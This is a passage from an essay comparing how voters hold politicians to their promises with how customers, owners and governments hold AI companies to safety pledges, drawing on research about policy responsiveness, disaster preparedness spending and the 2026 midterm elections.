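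Thomson and colleagues cite an international survey in which, in 31 of 33 countries, more people disagreed than agreed that members of parliament try to keep their promises. Yet in a summary for the American Journal of Political Science, they report that people can often tell whether a particular promise was kept. General distrust of politicians is therefore weak evidence that they break their promises, and Americans' low trust in AI companies is similarly weak evidence that those companies break theirs.

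Parties may keep a high share of their promises partly because the promises are modest. Thomson and colleagues acknowledge that parties may promise less when they expect obstacles, and some of the pledges only committed a party to leave things as they were.

US state policies often differ from what most of the state's residents want. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) estimated public support in each state for 39 policies on subjects such as abortion, education, health care and law enforcement. States were more likely to have a policy if it was more popular there, but a state's policy agreed with its own majority only about half the time.

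These two findings are compatible. Suppose every state adopts a policy once two-thirds of its people support it. Popular policies will then be more common than unpopular ones, but in every state where support is between half and two-thirds, the majority will not get its way. A state may also adopt a policy that most of its people oppose if the minority in favour is better organised.

Other measures give slightly higher figures. Matsusaka (2025) found that legislators voted with the majority in their districts 66% of the time. In earlier work on ten prominent issues in all 50 states, Matsusaka found that policy matched the majority view 59% of the time. Each issue had only two possible outcomes, so states choosing at random would have matched the majority 50% of the time. These figures probably understate how often governments do what people want, because researchers tend to study disputed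 policies and leave out the many that nearly everyone accepts.

Governing parties seem to keep most of their promises, but those promises differ greatly from what the public wants. Someone who checked only whether parties kept their promises would think they served the public well. The same person could make the same mistake about a company that weakens its pledges, as Anthropic did with its pause commitment.

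Public attention seems to narrow the gap between what policies say and what the public wants. *Democratic deficit on salient issues* confirms with newer data that state policy often departs from majority opinion, but finds some improvement on seven prominent health and immigration issues. States were more likely to change a policy to match public opinion when the majority was large. A large enough majority supports independent AI safety standards, but AI ranks low among the issues voters care about, so politicians may be nearly as free as companies to ignore that support.

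### Rewards for relief but not for prevention

A politician can have a good reason not to guard against a rare disaster, even if voters would certainly punish the politician if it happened. Suppose a mayor can pay for a flood barrier that cuts the yearly risk of a flood by one percentage point, or give the same money to residents. Over a four-year term, the barrier lowers the chance of a flood by about four points, so it raises the mayor's chance of re-election by only about that much, even if a flood would always lead to defeat. If the payments would raise it by five points, a mayor who mainly wants to stay in office will choose the payments.

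Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, looked for this pattern in American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared changes in each county's vote with federal spending there on disaster relief, such as payments to farmers who lost crops, and on preparedness, such as flood control. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

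Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief, but spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person in the three years before an election, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.77 percentage points. By this estimate, an extra vote cost the government about $27,000 in relief. Relief also went disproportionately to counties that had supported the president's party at the previous election, so officials may have used some of it to reward supporters.

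Preparedness was nevertheless a good investment. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1% more on it, or about $6.7 million over two presidential terms, reduced damage in the next term by about $49.4 million, which is $7.37 for each dollar spent. When they included savings in later terms, the estimate rose to about $15 for each dollar, assuming a 4% interest rate and a 6% annual loss in the effectiveness of flood defences and similar works.

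The $15 figure has a statistical margin of error of roughly $3 to $27, even if the assumptions about later terms are right. Even at $3, preparedness would have been worth more than it cost. The figure is also an average over past projects, and if the government had already chosen the most urgent ones, the next would save less. But it counts only damage to property and crops, so it leaves out any lives saved.

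Delay does not fully explain why voters ignored spending on disaster preparedness. Healy and Malhotra examined preparedness projects that began and ended within a single presidential term, when voters could easily have credited the right president, and found that these projects won no votes. Voters also gave no detectable reward for relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris. They rewarded only payments to individuals, which suggests that they noticed private gains more than public ones. An AI company's customers may similarly notice a better chatbot answer more readily than a safety test that protects strangers.

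Ignorance may be part of the reason. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) describes research by Michael Bechtel and a colleague, who found that people opposed spending on preparedness because they lacked information about its advantages, not because they had never experienced a disaster. If so, publishing safety test results could increase support for the tests. But information about AI safety is harder to present convincingly, because an AI developer has to describe a catastrophe that has never happened, whereas an engineer can point to floods that a barrier held back.

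Voters who understand the value of prevention could still discourage it if they suspect corruption. Gailmard and Patty (2019) argue in *Preventing Prevention* that voters often cannot tell whether a danger is large enough to justify the cost of preventing it, so the spending may look like a favour to contractors. Relief spending is less suspect because everyone can see the disaster. An honest official may therefore avoid useful prevention so as not to seem corrupt. AI companies face similar suspicion when they call for safety rules, since critics can accuse them of trying to burden smaller rivals.

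Voters might also punish politicians for events nobody could have prevented. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argued that President Woodrow Wilson lost about three percentage points in New Jersey's beach counties in 1916 because sharks had killed swimmers there that summer. They also found that voters punished governments for droughts and floods. Writing about the economy, Achen objects to calling such behaviour rational, since governments often have little control over the results voters judge them on.

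Fowler and Hall disputed the New Jersey result in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (2018). They looked at fatal shark attacks across the United States over more than a century and found no consistent effect on presidential elections. They also showed that the 1916 estimate depended heavily on choices such as which counties to compare. Achen and Bartels defended their analysis, but a single election in one state is a weak basis for a general claim about voters.

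Healy and Malhotra's data give little support to Achen and Bartels's view that voters punish bad luck. Counties that suffered more disaster damage gave slightly fewer votes to the president's party, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The difference was larger when Healy and Malhotra counted only damage in the year before the election, so Achen and Bartels could still be partly right.

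The dispute matters because punishment for bad luck gives nobody a reason to be careful. When voters would remove even a well-prepared mayor after a flood, the barrier helps the mayor only by making a flood less likely. If voters could recognise good preparation and forgive bad luck, the barrier would also protect the mayor when a flood came anyway. However, Ferejohn's model shows that even sensible voters may have to remove unlucky officials, because voters cannot see effort directly and an official who could always blame the weather would stop trying.

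The neglect of disaster preparedness is some evidence for the explanation based on weak punishment. Presidents face no commercial competition, yet they spent far more on disaster relief than on preparedness, so such competition is evidently not necessary for this kind of neglect. But politicians do compete for votes, and spending on preparedness leaves less for more popular things, so electoral competition may contribute.

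### Companies and politicians compared

Elections differ from markets in who judges, how often they judge, and what they can do about a broken promise. The table compares an elected government with a leading AI company.

| Feature | Elected government | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Citizens | Owners, by law; customers, through the market |
| Weight of each person | One vote each | Depends on shares owned or money spent |
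| Date of judgement | Fixed or limited by law | None; customers can leave at any time |
| Power of removal | Voters can remove the government | The board or controlling owners can remove executives |
| Rivals and critics | Opposition parties gain by exposing failures, and a free press reports them | The press reports failures, but rivals may share the damage |
| Bundled issues | One vote covers every policy | One purchase covers price, quality and safety |
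| Foreign publics | No vote | No say, except as customers or shareholders |
| Freedom to rewrite a promise | Wide, but voters can respond at the next election | Wide, with no set occasion for a response |

Customers can hold a company to account faster than voters can hold a government to account. A business that distrusts its AI supplier can often switch within weeks, while voters may have to wait four years. In Barro's example, yearly elections held the official to less than a third of the political income that voters had to allow when elections came every four years. A customer can also leave without persuading a majority to do the same.

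Foreigners may also have more influence over a company than over another country's government. An Australian bank can cancel a contract with an American AI company, even though Australians cannot vote in American presidential elections. Governments protect foreigners in some ways, for example through treaties, but an elected official who puts them before voters at home risks defeat. A company with customers in 100 countries has at least a commercial reason to care what people in each of them think.

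These advantages belong mainly to people who spend money. A bank that pays $10 million a year for AI has as much weight in the market as about 42,000 people who each pay $20 a month, and someone who buys nothing has none. Elections also exclude some of the people a government affects, including children and most resident foreigners. But unlike markets, they give a poor citizen living beside a dangerous plant the same vote as the plant's owner.

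Customers also judge companies by what they can observe. They will quickly leave a model that gives bad answers, but they may never learn that its developer skipped testing whether it could help someone make biological weapons. As in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the company may shift its effort to what customers notice. Politicians are similarly tempted to favour visible projects, but they have to defend their record against opponents whose job is to find its faults.

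Companies have less reason than opposition parties to expose a rival's broken promises. A party that does so hopes to win the votes its opponent loses. An AI company may win few customers, since most customers did not choose a model for its safety framework, and it may damage the whole industry's reputation. It may also have the same weakness itself, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind did when Anthropic made its pause commitment depend on rivals.

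Firms differ from elected politicians most in who can remove their leaders. Voters can replace a government if they dislike its record on AI, but the public cannot replace a company's directors, and sometimes even most of its shareholders cannot. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has long controlled a majority of the votes through shares that carry extra voting rights. Even a board that can legally dismiss a chief executive may be unable to make the dismissal last. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but he returned within days.

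Some companies have tried to give the public a representative, as Anthropic did with its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The public does not choose the trust's members and cannot remove them. They may be what Fearon calls "good types" and protect the public well, but outsiders have no way to punish them if they do not.

Bundling weakens both voters' control over politicians and customers' control over firms. A voter who wants strict AI rules may support a party that opposes them because of its policies on tax or health care. A customer who wants a safer model may buy a riskier one because it writes better code. Unlike customers, voters can press a government to create a specialised regulator, or vote directly on a single question where the law allows it.

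A politician can abandon a promise as freely as a company can, and governments sometimes do so soon after an election. But the politician knows roughly when voters will next judge them, and that opponents will remind voters of the broken promise. Anthropic chose when to replace its safety policy, and no vote followed. A company could imitate part of the electoral system by promising not to weaken its framework for a fixed period, or by letting an outside body decide on any weakening, but it would still decide for itself how much control to give up.

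### Why following public opinion can go wrong

More public control can make decisions worse, because an official who depends on public approval may do what is popular instead of what is right. *The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) compares decisions by referendum, by politicians who seek re-election, and by officials such as judges who do not answer to voters. In the paper's model, politicians want both to stay in office and to leave a legacy. If they want to stay in office strongly enough, they follow public opinion even when they know it is mistaken.

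Suppose a government has to decide whether to delay a new AI model, and the public is right about such questions 60% of the time. A politician who always follows the public is also right 60% of the time, however much the politician knows. An independent official knows the right answer and chooses it if they share the public's aims, but chooses the opposite if they don't. If there is an 80% chance that the official shares those aims, the official is right 80% of the time and should decide. If the chance is only 40%, the public would do better to decide for itself.

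Independence from voters is most useful when the public is badly informed and the official has no reason to work against the public. Elected politicians have an advantage when voters can learn from results, because voters can then remove those who do not share their aims. That advantage is small for rare disasters, since voters may wait decades for a result.

Maskin and Tirole's reasoning supports an expert regulator with secure tenure and no shares in the industry better than it supports leaving AI companies to decide for themselves. The companies know far more about their models than voters do, but a company may lose billions by delaying a release, while a judge earns the same salary whichever side wins. Company leaders may still share the public's aims, and some of their past decisions suggest that they partly do, but the public has much less reason to assume this of them than of a judge.

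Majorities can also be unfair to minorities. If most people gained slightly from faster AI development and a few bore a serious risk, a politician who followed the polls would accept that risk on behalf of the few. A judge might protect the minority, and so might a company whose leaders felt responsible for it. Agreement with the majority is a useful test of whether those in power follow public wishes, but a policy can pass that test and still be unfair to some of the people it affects.

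### Company money and public votes

Companies also try to influence the politicians who might regulate them. In August 2025, backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million in promised funding. It favours light national rules over stricter laws that vary by state. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. The industry is divided over regulation, at least in public.

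Political spending can weaken pledges as well as laws. In the earlier example based on Maxwell and colleagues' model, people could gain 10 − 4 = 6 by campaigning for a law, so a pledge had to be worth slightly more than 6 to stop them. If the industry spends enough on elections to halve the campaign's chance of success, people can expect to gain only 5 − 4 = 1 by campaigning, and a pledge worth slightly more than 1 is enough. The industry saves money if the political spending costs less than the safety measures it lets companies avoid.

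Spending against regulation does not fit the simplest account of competition, in which companies trapped in a race should welcome a law that binds them all. The backers of Leading the Future may have feared that American rules would help Chinese rivals, or that differing state laws would be expensive to follow. They may also have expected to profit from a faster race. Anthropic's donation fits the competition account better, although stricter rules could also favour a company that already has many of the safeguards they require.

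Politicians have their own reasons to prefer a voluntary pledge to a law. A law takes months to pass and creates opponents, and if it prevents a disaster, nobody will thank the politicians who passed it. A signing ceremony gives them an achievement that voters can see at once. President Trump and the six companies signed the White House Accord five weeks before the midterm elections. The election may not have determined the Accord's form, because Trump also had his own reasons to oppose a slowdown, but the timing suited a government that wanted to show concern without imposing burdens.

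The public's control over AI companies can therefore fail at two points. Voters may not hold politicians responsible for preventing rare harms, and politicians may then not hold the companies responsible. A company that deals mainly with the government can satisfy officials who want a quick success, even if the voters they represent want binding rules.

The midterm elections on 3 November 2026 gave some indication of whether voters would change this. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. These are mostly harms that people already see or expect to feel themselves, like the losses that disaster relief repays. Reducing catastrophic risk is more like preparing for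 disasters, which did not win presidents votes.

Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The AI industry's campaign groups did poorly, while groups that favoured safety did well. This suggests money alone could not buy the result the industry wanted. It is weaker evidence that voters rewarded candidates for their views on AI, because campaign groups choose whom to support and may back candidates who would have won anyway. In a year when one party did so well, groups that supported more of its candidates would have looked successful whatever voters thought about AI.

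The exceptions are what we would expect if combining many issues into one vote were part of the problem. Someone voting for Congress has to weigh AI against the economy, immigration and everything else, whereas a ballot measure covers one question. A single issue can also decide a local race more easily than a national one. AI may therefore have influenced few seats in Congress even if many voters had firm views about it.

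Politicians can act on the election result without believing that AI decided it. Those who saw industry-backed candidates lose may now think it safer to support strict rules, and WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda. Transformer thought strong legislation had become much more likely. The new members take their seats in January 2027, but a binding law will need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.
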